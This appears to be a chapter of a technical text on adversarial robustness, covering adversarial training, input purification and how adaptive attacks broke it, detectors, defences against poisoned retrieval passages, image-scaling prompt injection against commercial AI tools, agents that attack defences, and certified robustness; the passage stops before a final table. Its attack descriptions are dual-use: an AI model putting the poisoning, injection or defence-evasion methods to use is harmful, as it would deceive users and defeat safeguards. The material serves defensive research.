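The large gap between training and test images suggests that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning. A new theorem shows that, in one sense, it does not. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, consider a learner that wants to match the best classifier in some family. The family's VC dimension d is the largest number of inputs to which its classifiers can give every possible combination of two labels. If some classifier in the family makes no errors even under attack, the number of examples needed to bring the robust error rate down to r, with a probability of failure of at most q, is proportional to

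(d + log(1/q)) / r.

When no perfect classifier exists, the divisor is r². Whatever changes the attacker may make, both formulas match those for ordinary learning up to a constant factor. Earlier bounds could grow exponentially with d.

The theorem concerns the hardest possible data. Earlier researchers have proved that on some easier data, ordinary learning needs very few examples while robust learning needs many. The theorem is therefore consistent with the gap seen in practice.

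Standard adversarial training tries to choose the single classifier that does best on the attacked training examples. For some families of classifiers, this can fail however many examples there are. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead train classifiers on random subsets, each containing about half of the examples, and let the classifiers vote. The exact method uses every possible subset and assumes that each classifier is the best possible one under a perfect attack. Neither requirement is practical for a large network, but the proof suggests that voting could help robust models generalise.

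### Training on altered text

For text, the inner maximum is taken over word substitutions instead of small changes to pixels. If each of 20 words has four synonyms, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, versions of the sentence. Trainers therefore use a search such as TextFooler's, which took 166 queries per short film review. At that rate, attacking 10,000 reviews would take 1.66 million runs of the model for each pass through the data. If a substitution changes a review's meaning, such as "riveting" to "baffling", but the label stays "positive", the model also learns from a wrong example.

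Changing the words' embeddings takes less computation. Embeddings are continuous, so the trainer can use PGD as with images. But small changes may not reach the embedding of any real synonym. In the earlier HotFlip example, the embeddings (0.2, 0.5) and (0.6, −0.1) are 0.72 apart, so training within a distance of 0.1 would never include that replacement. It also wouldn't include an attack that adds words.

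A third method trains the model on complete attacks. In Howe and colleagues' scaling study, this made language-model classifiers much harder to fool. But the protection carried over only partly to new attacks, and it largely disappeared when the attacker moved the added tokens to the start of the message.

Models that answer questions about images can be trained on images altered by an attack. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) does this both when CLIP learns to match images with captions and when LLaVA, a vision-language model, learns to follow instructions. The resulting models were more robust than earlier ones and remained broadly useful. This training protects against altered images but not misleading text.

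### Training against planted passages

For a retriever, the inner problem would be to find the planted passage that outranks a genuine one by the widest margin. In the bridge example, the false passage scored 0.94 and the report of the opening 0.92, so training would adjust the encoder until the report scored higher. This could work against passages with recognisable patterns, such as a repeated question or a string of optimised tokens. It is less promising against a well-written false report, which may be just as relevant to the question as a true one. Changing the passage encoder also means recomputing the vector of every stored passage.

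In 2017, Jia and Liang ran the closest early test of adversarial training for the model that writes the answer. They retrained a question-answering model on paragraphs containing their distracting sentences, and it learned to ignore them. The model did badly again when they moved the distracting sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers.

A trainer could use more varied attacks, mixing planted passages with genuine ones and rewarding the correct answer. If the correct answer is 1931, and two passages give 1931 while one gives 1947, the model can learn to compare them. But if all three give 1947, it can answer correctly only by ignoring them and relying on what it already knows. Training on many such cases could make it ignore documents that correct its outdated knowledge, and providing those corrections is one of the main reasons to use retrieval.

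## Cleaning the input before the model reads it

Adversarial training changes the model. Another defense, which takes less computation, leaves the model unchanged and puts a step before it to remove whatever the attacker added to the input. If f is the classifier and g is the cleaning step, the defended system returns f(g(x)) for an input x. An operator can add such a step to a model that someone else trained. Many versions have worked well when attackers did not know about the cleaning step, but few have worked against attackers who did.

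### What simple image filters remove

JPEG compression represents each small block of an image as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, then rounds the fine ones more heavily. An attack's changes often look like fine noise, so the rounding erases many of them.

Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi published in 2017, reduces the number of brightness levels in an image or replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. It then compares the model's outputs for the original and squeezed images and treats a large difference as a sign of attack.

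Random resizing, which Xie and colleagues published in 2018, enlarges a 299 × 299 image by a random amount, then adds a border to bring it to 331 × 331. This moves the adversarial pattern away from the positions the attacker computed it for.

These filters work best against attacks that search for the smallest change that will alter the label. Such attacks stop just past the decision boundary, so a slight disturbance can push the image back across it.

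Input filters do less against an attacker who uses the whole budget. Suppose a filter rounds each pixel to the nearest of five levels: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 ≈ 0.031 per pixel raises one pixel from 0.55 to 0.581, and the filter rounds both values to 0.5. The attacker raises another pixel from 0.60 to 0.631, which changes its rounded value from 0.5 to 0.75. If pixel values are evenly spread, about one pixel in eight crosses a rounding threshold, and each of those moves by 0.25, eight times as far as the attacker moved it. The average shift is still 0.031, so the attack has about the same effect on a linear score as it would without the filter.

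However, rounding hides the gradient. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the computed gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the pixel. Researchers call this gradient masking. The attacker's usual search fails even though adversarial examples still exist.

### Replacing the missing gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers claimed that all nine resisted white-box attacks, but gave no proofs. Seven of the defences relied on gradient masking. The team broke six of those completely and the seventh partially, within the limits that each defence's designers had set for the attacker.

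Their main technique uses the fact that a cleaning step is supposed to leave an ordinary image nearly unchanged. If g(x) ≈ x, then the slope of g is roughly 1, and

gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, computed at the point g(x).

The attacker runs the image through the real filter and the classifier, but skips the filter when computing the gradient. In the rounding example, the attacker computes the gradient at the rounded pixel value of 0.5 and uses it to change the original value of 0.60. Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the search still finds an adversarial example. This method is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

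To attack a defence that involves randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. Random resizing has 12,528 combinations of size and position, but the attacker needs only a sample of them at each step. The resulting images fooled the classifier in ten out of ten random draws, although the defence's designers had called an attack over many combinations "computationally impossible".

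The table compares each defence's accuracy under its designers' own attack with its accuracy under Athalye and colleagues' attack.

| Defence | What it does | Designers' attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing | changes the image's size and position | 32.8% | 0% |
| Input transformations | crops, compresses or rebuilds the image, for example from patches of clean ones | over 60% | 0% |
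| Thermometer encoding | turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | moves the image towards what a generative model considers likely | 46% | 9% |

Athalye and colleagues partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces an image of a digit with the closest one that an image generator can produce. Their attack succeeded on 45 per cent of images. They also found digits that the generator could produce but the classifier got wrong. If Defense-GAN always found the closest image, it would leave those digits unchanged, so it worked partly because it was imprecise.

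Cleaning can also weaken a better defence when the two are combined. A model that used both thermometer encoding and adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80 per cent under attack. The new attack cut this to 30 per cent, well below what adversarial training achieved alone. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the model had never learned to resist a strong one.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is masking gradients:

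- Attacks with one step do better than attacks with many.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A much larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The thermometer model showed the second sign before anyone had broken it. Adversarial examples transferred from another model cut its accuracy to 67 per cent, while the designers' white-box attack left it at 80.

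### Detectors

A system can refuse to label an image that a detector flags as suspicious, instead of trying to repair it. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detectors, mostly by adding the detector's score to the attack's loss, so that the attack searched for an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts.

Researchers responded by testing their own defences against adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, whose designers had all attempted an adaptive evaluation. No single attack worked on all thirteen.

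The detector in *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026), an improvement on earlier ones, keeps the original classifier and adds a second network, the verifier, trained to check its answers. If the classifier labels an image "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.1, the anomaly score is 0.9. The system rejects the image if the score exceeds a threshold, which is set for each label so that about 5 per cent of clean images are rejected. The verifier's training data includes images designed to fool both networks.

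The researchers then ran targeted attacks on the classifier and verifier together, using three image datasets. The table shows how often the detector accepted inputs that had fooled the classifier.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | STL-10 (larger photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | 57% | 56–57% | 51% |
| L2, 3.0 | 96% | 95% | 38% |

The verifier improves on four older kinds of detector, which accepted 97 to 100 per cent of the L∞ attacks aimed at them, but it still accepts more than half of the attacks. The two budgets may explain much of the difference between the rows. On a 32 × 32 colour image, an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of at most 1.7, so the L2 attacker could make considerably larger changes. On STL-10's 96 × 96 images, the same L∞ budget allows an L2 change of up to 5.2, and the L2 attack did worse.

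Most of the gain came from training on attacks. Without this training, the detector accepted 99.8 per cent of L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. The verifier therefore works much like an adversarially trained classifier, and it similarly loses accuracy on clean images. It labelled 85.7 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.4 per cent for the original classifier.

### Purification with diffusion models

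PixelDefend and Defense-GAN used the generative models of their day. Diffusion models offered a stronger version of the same idea. Nie and colleagues introduced the best-known method, DiffPure, in 2022. It first mixes the image with random noise z:

noisy image = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z.

The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier labels the result. With a = 0.9, close to the setting for CIFAR-10, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1. An L∞ budget of 8/255 is 0.063 on that scale, so the noise is about five times as large as the attacker's change and largely hides it. More noise would hide larger changes, but it would also erase details that the classifier needs.

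Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of about 71 per cent on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, comparable to that of the best adversarially trained networks of the time. But the attack was hard to run properly, because each purification involves many passes through a large network and fresh random noise. The gradient therefore takes a lot of computation and differs every time. In 2023 Lee and Kim used PGD with gradients averaged over the randomness and computed through a shortened version of the denoising. Their attack reduced the robust accuracy of one of the same classifiers to about 47 per cent.

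*DiffBreak*, by Kassis and colleagues, also found that earlier tests had computed some of the gradients incorrectly and had purified each attacked image only once. A real attacker can submit the same image again, and the purification will use a new random draw. If an image fools the system 30 per cent of the time, at least one of ten independent submissions will succeed with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97 per cent. The defence collapsed when Kassis and colleagues took this into account. Purifying several copies and taking a majority vote restored some robustness, but another attack, adapted from a method for removing image watermarks, defeated that as well.

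They also questioned the basic argument for purification, which is that the diffusion model pulls an altered image back towards natural ones. The diffusion model is itself a neural network, so an attacker can run a gradient attack through the whole system and make the purifier produce an image that the classifier gets wrong.

### Cleaning steps that help the attacker

Compressing an image can make a model easier to fool if the attacker alters the image afterwards. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) found that the FGSM attack cut a network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 23.4 per cent for ordinary images and to 8.5 per cent for images compressed before the attack. They argue that compression discards some of the detail that supports the correct label, which moves the image closer to the decision boundary.

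Compression can help defend a model when it happens after the attack, because it may erase part of what the attacker added. If the image was compressed before the attack, the compression removed only some of the evidence the model uses to label it. This could happen when an attacker downloads and alters a picture that a social network has already compressed.

Compression helps most against weak attacks. On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced the same type of network to 0 per cent accuracy with or without compression. Compression probably also causes some errors when there is no attack, which would explain part of the gap on CIFAR-100.

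Resizing can let an attacker choose the image the model receives. Most classifiers accept images of one fixed size, so the system shrinks larger ones first. Suppose it shrinks a picture from 2,240 × 2,240 pixels to 224 × 224 by keeping the nearest pixel at each position, which uses only one pixel in 100. An attacker who changes just those pixels controls the entire small image, while a person looking at the large one sees at most a faint speckle. Xiao and colleagues demonstrated these image-scaling attacks in 2019. The attacker needs to know the resizing method and the target size, but nothing else about the classifier.

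In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits used the same trick against commercial AI systems, including Google's Gemini command-line tool. Shrinking a harmless-looking picture revealed written instructions, which the model followed. The attack is fairly simple to prevent. Quiring and colleagues showed in 2020 that resizing methods that average all the pixels in each area resist it, because the attacker then has to visibly change most of the picture. A system can also show users the image that the model will receive.

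### Whether AI agents can do the breaking

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can carry out such attacks. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images and must produce adversarial versions of the images within a fixed budget. It succeeds if the model's accuracy falls below half its ordinary level.

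The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from 46 research papers and 24 that Google had rewritten as clear teaching exercises. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the research code, breaking 11 of the 51 defences (21 per cent), and it broke 13 of the 24 exercises. An agent built on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises (75 per cent) but only six or nine of the research defences (the paper gives both figures). General-purpose coding agents, without the researchers' step-by-step procedure, broke none.

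The procedure shows where the best agent got stuck on the 51:

| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Compute a gradient through it | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a many-step attack work | 11 |

Many failures came from ordinary software problems. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked. Other failures came from gradient masking. When the gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agents never found the right fix, even though Athalye and colleagues had published one seven years earlier. Giving an agent the paper that described how to break a particular defence did not help much.

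These scores are for models from early 2025. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the 21 per cent score is a poor guide to what they can do at the end of 2026. An attack cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so a designer could afford to have an agent attack every new defence before publishing it. Similarly, many language-model safeguards that stopped fixed attacks have failed against attacks designed for them.

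### Cleaning text

Filters can block some text attacks completely, because software can list the characters it will accept. Deleting invisible characters and reordering codes stops attacks that depend on them, even if the attacker knows about the filter. However, it can also damage legitimate text, mainly in certain languages. Persian spelling uses the invisible character U+200C, and text that mixes Arabic or Hebrew with English may need codes that set its direction.

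Look-alike letters from different alphabets are harder to clean up. Standard Unicode normalisation converts variants of a character, such as the wide "ａ" used in East Asian text, to the ordinary form, but it doesn't convert the Cyrillic "а" to the Latin "a" because they are different letters. Converting them requires a separate table of look-alikes, and applying it everywhere would corrupt real Russian words. A filter can instead flag words that mix two alphabets, which are rare in ordinary writing. This catches "frее" with two Cyrillic letters but may miss a word written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes.

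A spelling corrector has to guess the intended word. In 2019 Pruthi and colleagues showed that one well-chosen character edit per review cut a BERT film-review classifier's accuracy from 90.3 to 45.8 per cent. Putting a word-recognition network in front of the classifier raised accuracy to 75 per cent. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because some misspellings are ambiguous. A corrector can easily turn "mooP" back into "mood", but "llps" could be "lips" or "Alps", and an attacker can look for misspellings that the corrector resolves wrongly. The corrector may also change names and technical terms that were correct, and it does not stop attacks that replace words with synonyms.

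Paraphrasing and perplexity filtering target the strange strings that gradient searches produce. A paraphraser rewrites the text in ordinary language, which removes the exact tokens the attack depends on. Paraphrasing requires a call to a language model for each text and may lose details that matter. A perplexity filter may also reject harmless tables, code and unusual names.

In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) tested both defenses on documents planted for retrieval systems to find. Both worked against many gradient-made documents but not against fluent ones. In a collection of passages for Natural Questions, unaltered documents had an average perplexity of 143. Adding tokens chosen by HotFlip raised the average to 989 for one retriever and 5,726 for another. But documents that included the question averaged 119, and those paraphrased by a language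 model trained for the purpose averaged 74. Any upper limit on perplexity low enough to remove these documents would remove more of the genuine text.

### Filters at the retrieval stage

Pathmanathan and colleagues proposed two defences that change how the retriever scores documents. RAGPart relies on the fact that each part of an honest document is usually about the same subject as the whole:

1. Split each document into five fragments and compute a vector for each.
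2. Average the vectors of every possible group of three fragments, which gives ten versions of the document.
3. Run the search ten times, once with each set of versions.
4. Return the documents that appear most often in the results.

Suppose an attacker adds a copy of the question to an irrelevant document. The fragment containing the question scores 0.9, and the other four fragments score 0.2 each. Of the ten possible groups of three fragments, six include the high-scoring fragment and average (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3 ≈ 0.43, while the other four groups average 0.2. A legitimate document whose fragments all score 0.5 therefore always ranks above it.

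RAGMask hides ten tokens of a retrieved document at a time and recalculates the document's similarity to the question. If hiding a block lowers the similarity by more than a set tolerance, RAGMask removes that block, then ranks the documents again. This removes text that was added only to get the document retrieved. It can also remove the sentence that answers the question from a legitimate document, since that sentence is often the most similar to the question.

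The table gives results for Natural Questions. In the attack columns, a success means the retriever fetched at least one planted document. The attacker used the trained paraphraser, the strongest attack against most of these retrievers. The last two columns show how often the retriever found at least one relevant document without an attack. Each cell gives the figure without the defence, then with it.

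| Retriever | Attack success, RAGPart | Attack success, RAGMask | Relevant document found, RAGPart | Relevant document found, RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 91% → 6% | 91% → 8% | 78% → 54% | 78% → 69% |
| ANCE | 79% → 3% | 79% → 8% | 55% → 18% | 55% → 35% |
| Multilingual E5 | 81% → 7% | 81% → 4% | 94% → 76% | 94% → 80% |
| GTE Large | 70% → 5% | 70% → 7% | 69% → 49% | 69% → 59% |

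Both defences stopped nearly all the attacks but made ordinary searches noticeably worse. The RAGMask columns are not quite comparable, because RAGMask hid one token at a time for ordinary searches and ten at a time for attacks. A test on financial questions used the same setting for attacks and ordinary searches. With a tolerance of 0.01, the success rate of attacks fell from 95 to 7 per cent, and that of ordinary searches fell from 74 to 66 per cent. Raising the tolerance to 0.05 brought ordinary searches back to 73 per cent, but attack success rose to 28 per cent.

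None of these attackers had designed documents to get past the defences. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that beating RAGPart would take fragments with unusually large vectors, which a system could detect. An attacker who can write the whole document can beat it more easily by making every fragment relevant. The researchers accept that their methods cannot stop a plain false statement that fits the question, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The false reports in PoisonedRAG are of this kind.

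### Checking the answer with a second search

ShieldRAG works at a later stage, where the system can compare what different passages claim. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, describe the procedure, which would handle the question about the bridge as follows:

1. Remove retrieved passages that share unusually few or unusually many words with the question.
2. Have the language model answer from each remaining passage alone. This might give two candidates, 1931 and 1947.
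3. Rewrite the question around each candidate and search again, leaving out the passages already used.
4. Have the model discard irrelevant, conflicting or unsupported claims from the new passages.
5. Have the model write down what it already knows about the question, and answer from both.

The test mixed three kinds of planted passage, with five planted and five retrieved passages for each question. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell gives the share of correct answers followed by the attack success rate, except in the first column, where the model answered without any documents.

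| Dataset | No documents | No defence | TrustRAG | ShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 56% correct | 10%, 88% | 45%, 21% | 57%, 14% |
| Natural Questions | 81% correct | 30%, 64% | 68%, 13% | 77%, 5% |
| MS MARCO | 82% correct | 36%, 66% | 75%, 14% | 80%, 10% |

ShieldRAG did better than TrustRAG, the filter that removes clusters of similar passages. But its accuracy under this attack was about the same as the model's with no documents. The model could already answer most of the questions without retrieval, and the defence let it do so. In one example, the retrieved passages contained no reliable information about how many seasons a television series had, and the correct answer came from the model itself. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well the defence would work for recent or obscure facts, for which people need retrieval most. The defence also made nine calls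 to the language model per question instead of one and took almost five times as long.

Wei and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the first filter and its thresholds. The attacker had GPT-4o rewrite planted passages, up to ten times per question, until their word overlap fell within the accepted range. On HotpotQA, the attack success rate rose from 20 to 27 per cent and accuracy fell from 56 to 51 per cent. The loss was modest, but the attacker targeted only step 1. Someone who knew the whole procedure could also plant passages for the second search, such as a false history of the events of 1947 that mentions the bridge's opening. Wei and colleagues did not test an attacker who coordinates passages in this way or adjusts them after seeing the final answers.

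### Tracing influential words

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a last method, TRACE, which uses gradients, which attackers also use, to find planted passages. For each retrieved passage, TRACE computes how much each token affects the probability that the model will begin its reply with "Yes, the answer is:". It ignores punctuation, common words and words from the question, and keeps the five most influential tokens. If the same word or phrase appears among them in at least four of five passages, TRACE repeats the calculation with that phrase as the model's reply. It raises an alarm if an influential token then recurs in at least three passages.

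In the bridge example, five planted passages would all contain "1947", and that token would strongly affect the model's reply in each. The operator can therefore also use TRACE to identify the answer the attacker wanted.

With these settings, TRACE detected 88 per cent of PoisonedRAG attacks and named at least part of the false answer in 81 per cent. It raised false alarms on 13 per cent of clean questions. The calculation cannot distinguish agreement among planted passages from agreement among genuine ones. When at least three genuine passages directly supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate rose to 39 per cent, though that figure comes from only 17 questions, each tested on three models.

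False alarms would be a serious problem in ordinary use. If attackers targeted one question in 1,000, then among 100,000 questions TRACE would catch about 88 of the 100 attacks and raise about 13,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 150 would be real. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using it as a first check before a closer one, not to block answers by itself.

The attacks in these tests always used five planted passages per question, and the attacker did not know about TRACE. An attacker who did could plant only one or two passages, though the attack would succeed less often when there are also legitimate passages. The attacker could also vary how the passages express the false answer, writing "1947" in one and "two years after the war ended" in another, so that no single token recurs often enough for TRACE to flag it.

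## Defences that come with a proof

We can prove that no single change could get the spam message past the toy spam filter, because no word had enough weight. Researchers call such a guarantee a certificate. It covers one input, one kind of change and one limit on the size of that change. Within those limits, it holds whatever method the attacker uses, even if the attacker knows every weight.

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Unlike measured robust accuracy, it is a lower bound on accuracy against the best possible attacker. An input without a certificate may still be safe, because most methods fail to find some proofs that exist.

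### Randomised smoothing

The best-known method for large image classifiers adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the exact radius that such a vote can guarantee. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Make 100 copies of the image, adding noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Take the classifier's most common label, A, as the candidate.
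2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get label A.
3. From this count, compute p_A, a lower limit on the true probability of A, with 99.9 per cent confidence.
4. If p_A is above one half, return A and a certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

If p_B is an upper limit on the probability of any other label, the certified L2 radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ again turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose that σ = 0.5 and 90,300 of the 100,000 copies are labelled "cat". The lower limit p_A is then about 0.9, so all other labels together have a probability of at most 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64. No change with an L2 size below 0.64 can alter the label.

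The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the image, and an attack moves the whole cloud by δ. We know only that the classifier labels at least 90 per cent of the original cloud "cat". The worst classifier that fits this description has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, with its errors on the side the cloud moves towards.

Then only the distance along δ matters, and in that direction the cloud is a bell curve. The boundary cuts off the last 10 per cent of the curve, so it lies 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the centre. A move of 0.3 lowers the share labelled "cat" to about 75 per cent, and the share falls to half only when a move of 0.64 brings the centre to the boundary. Any other classifier that labels 90 per cent of the original cloud "cat" keeps at least as large a share after the same move. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed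 from these probabilities alone.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the original network is most likely to give when noise is added to the input. Each certificate also has at most a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, because p_A, the probability of that label, is estimated from a sample.

The number of copies limits the radius, even if every copy gets the same label. With σ = 0.5, the largest possible radius is about 0.75 for 100 copies, 1.6 for 10,000 and 1.9 for 100,000. More noise raises the limit but hides more of the picture.

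### Results and costs on ImageNet

Noise with σ = 0.5 has a standard deviation of half the range from black to white, and ordinary classifiers do badly on images with that much noise. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their network on noisy photographs. Its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67 per cent with σ = 0.25 to 44 per cent with σ = 1.

Later methods remove the noise before classification, so the votes can come from an existing classifier. Salman, Sun and colleagues trained a denoiser in *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) and nearly matched the earlier certificates when they had access to the classifier's weights. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used an off-the-shelf diffusion model instead and beat all earlier certified defences on ImageNet for radii up to 2.

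The denoiser sometimes estimates the noise incorrectly and produces an image unlike those the classifier has learned. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for noise that caused especially harmful mistakes and trained the classifier on the results. The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet, and its last three rows come from their tests.

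| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images, 2019 | 49% | 37% | not given | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoiser, existing classifier | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% | 13% |
| Same, classifier trained on denoised images | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 22% |
| Same, classifier trained on the worst noise found, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The last three rows are based on only 100 images, so each figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The gain over the best earlier work may also be small, since *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already reported 53 per cent at radius 1.5.

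These methods resemble the diffusion purification that attackers broke, but they guarantee less. Those attacks allowed L∞ changes of up to 8/255, which can have an L2 size of 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 46.6 per cent of the dataset's images even at the smaller L2 radius of 1.

Certificates are slow to compute. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for each one. A prediction without a radius took 0.15 seconds because it used only 100 copies, but the system abstained on 12 per cent of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1 per cent. An attacker can also force abstentions by moving an image to a point where the vote is nearly tied. Hedayatnia and colleagues used 10,000 copies per certificate, and each copy had to pass through a denoiser with 552 million weights and then a classifier.

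Newer certified defences need less computation. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) combines denoising and classification in one step. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates how noise passes through a local linear approximation of the network, which makes certification nearly ten times faster.

A single noise level does not suit every image. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) use one smoothed model to choose the noise level and another to label the image. They prove that the certificate remains valid as long as the chosen level stays the same throughout the certified region. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii. On ImageNet, the method gave relative gains of 8.6, 17.1 and 9.1 per cent at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. On CIFAR-10, it increased the computation needed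 for each prediction by about 60 per cent.

### Proofs from the network's own calculations

Smoothing treats the classifier as a sealed box. Other methods use its weights and involve no chance of sampling error.

Formal verification translates the network and the permitted changes to the input into a set of equations and inequalities. A solver then either finds a change that alters the label or proves that none exists. Many networks use units that output max(0, z), which is 0 when z is negative and z when it is positive. With n such units, the solver can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of these two cases to rule out. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units.

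Interval bounds are faster to compute than exact bounds but less precise. They replace each number in the network with a range that must contain it. Suppose an attacker can set input a anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4 and input b anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. A unit that computes max(0, 2a − b) must then output between 0.1 and 0.7. If the correct label's lead is 1.0 minus that output, the lead is at least 0.3, so the label cannot change.

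The ranges are often wider than necessary because the method does not track how numbers depend on one another. For example, two units might always output the same number, which lies in a range 0.2 wide. If a third unit subtracts one output from the other, the result is always zero, but interval bounds give −0.2 to 0.2. These errors build up from layer to layer. Training a network to keep its worst-case bound low makes the ranges much tighter.

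A third approach limits how fast the output can change. If moving the input by a distance of 1 never changes a score by more than K, a two-label classifier with score s has a certified radius of |s|/K. For a deep network, multiplying the limits of its layers gives a valid K, but it is usually far larger than necessary. Ten layers with a limit of 2 each give K = 1,024, so a score of 3 certifies a radius of only 0.003.

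*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building the network from operations that never increase distances, such as rotations, so that K = 1. LipNeXt has up to 2 billion weights, although researchers had long regarded such methods as hard to scale. On ImageNet it reached a certified accuracy of 22.4 per cent at radius 1, and a version trained for a smaller radius of 36/255 ≈ 0.14 reached 41.2 per cent. Smoothing certifies many more images at radius 1 with the help of large pretrained models, but LipNeXt computes its certificate in a single run, without sampling error.

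### Certifying word substitutions

Interval bounds also work for text, as *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) explains. For each word, the defender takes the embeddings of its permitted substitutes, finds the smallest and largest value in each coordinate, and passes these ranges through the network. If the correct label still scores highest in the worst case, no combination of substitutes can change the model's label. A single calculation covers every combination, including all 95 trillion versions of the 20-word sentence mentioned earlier.

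The bounds work for small networks but become useless for deep ones. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) could not obtain a meaningful result for BERT with them, because the ranges grew exponentially with depth. Its own method certified 76.45 per cent of IMDB film reviews and 90.58 per cent of Yelp reviews, about 7 percentage points more than the best alternatives. An earlier method, SAFER, gained some robustness but lowered ordinary accuracy from 96 to 82 per cent.

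These certificates cover only words on the list of substitutes, not a synonym missing from the list, a misspelling or an added sentence. If the list includes words that change the meaning, a certificate may guarantee the same label for texts that should have different ones.

### Voting over retrieved passages

For a retrieval system, the natural limit on an attacker is the number of passages they can plant, whatever the passages say. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a defence called RobustRAG. The language model answers from each passage alone, and RobustRAG then combines the answers, so a planted passage can corrupt only one of them.

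Suppose the system retrieves nine passages about the bridge. Eight lead to the answer 1931 and one to 1947. If an attacker replaces three of the eight with passages that lead to 1947, the vote is 5 to 4 and 1931 still wins. With four replaced, the vote is 4 to 5 and the answer changes. Each replacement removes a vote from one side and adds one to the other, so the original lead must be more than twice the number of replacements for the answer to stay the same.

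This works for multiple-choice questions, but free text needs another way to count. "It opened in 1931" and "1931" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG has two solutions:

- **Keywords.** The system counts how many answers contain each keyword, keeps the common ones, and asks the model to answer from those alone. If the threshold is two and no honest answer contains "1947", one planted passage cannot get it onto the list.
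- **Next-token probabilities.** The model predicts the next token from each passage separately, and the system adds up the probabilities. No passage can add more than 1 to any token's total. If the leading token is not far enough ahead, the system can use the one that the model would choose without any passages.

To certify the keyword method, the researchers sort keywords into those that will always pass the threshold, those that never can, and those that the attacker can make pass or fail. They then generate an answer for every possible combination and record the worst. This requires the uncorrupted passages and the correct answer, so it can measure how well the defence works on a test set but not whether a particular live answer is safe.

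The table gives results for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, using ten passages from Google Search per question. The multiple-choice test used a simple vote, and the other tests used keywords. A language model scored the biographies from 0 to 100.

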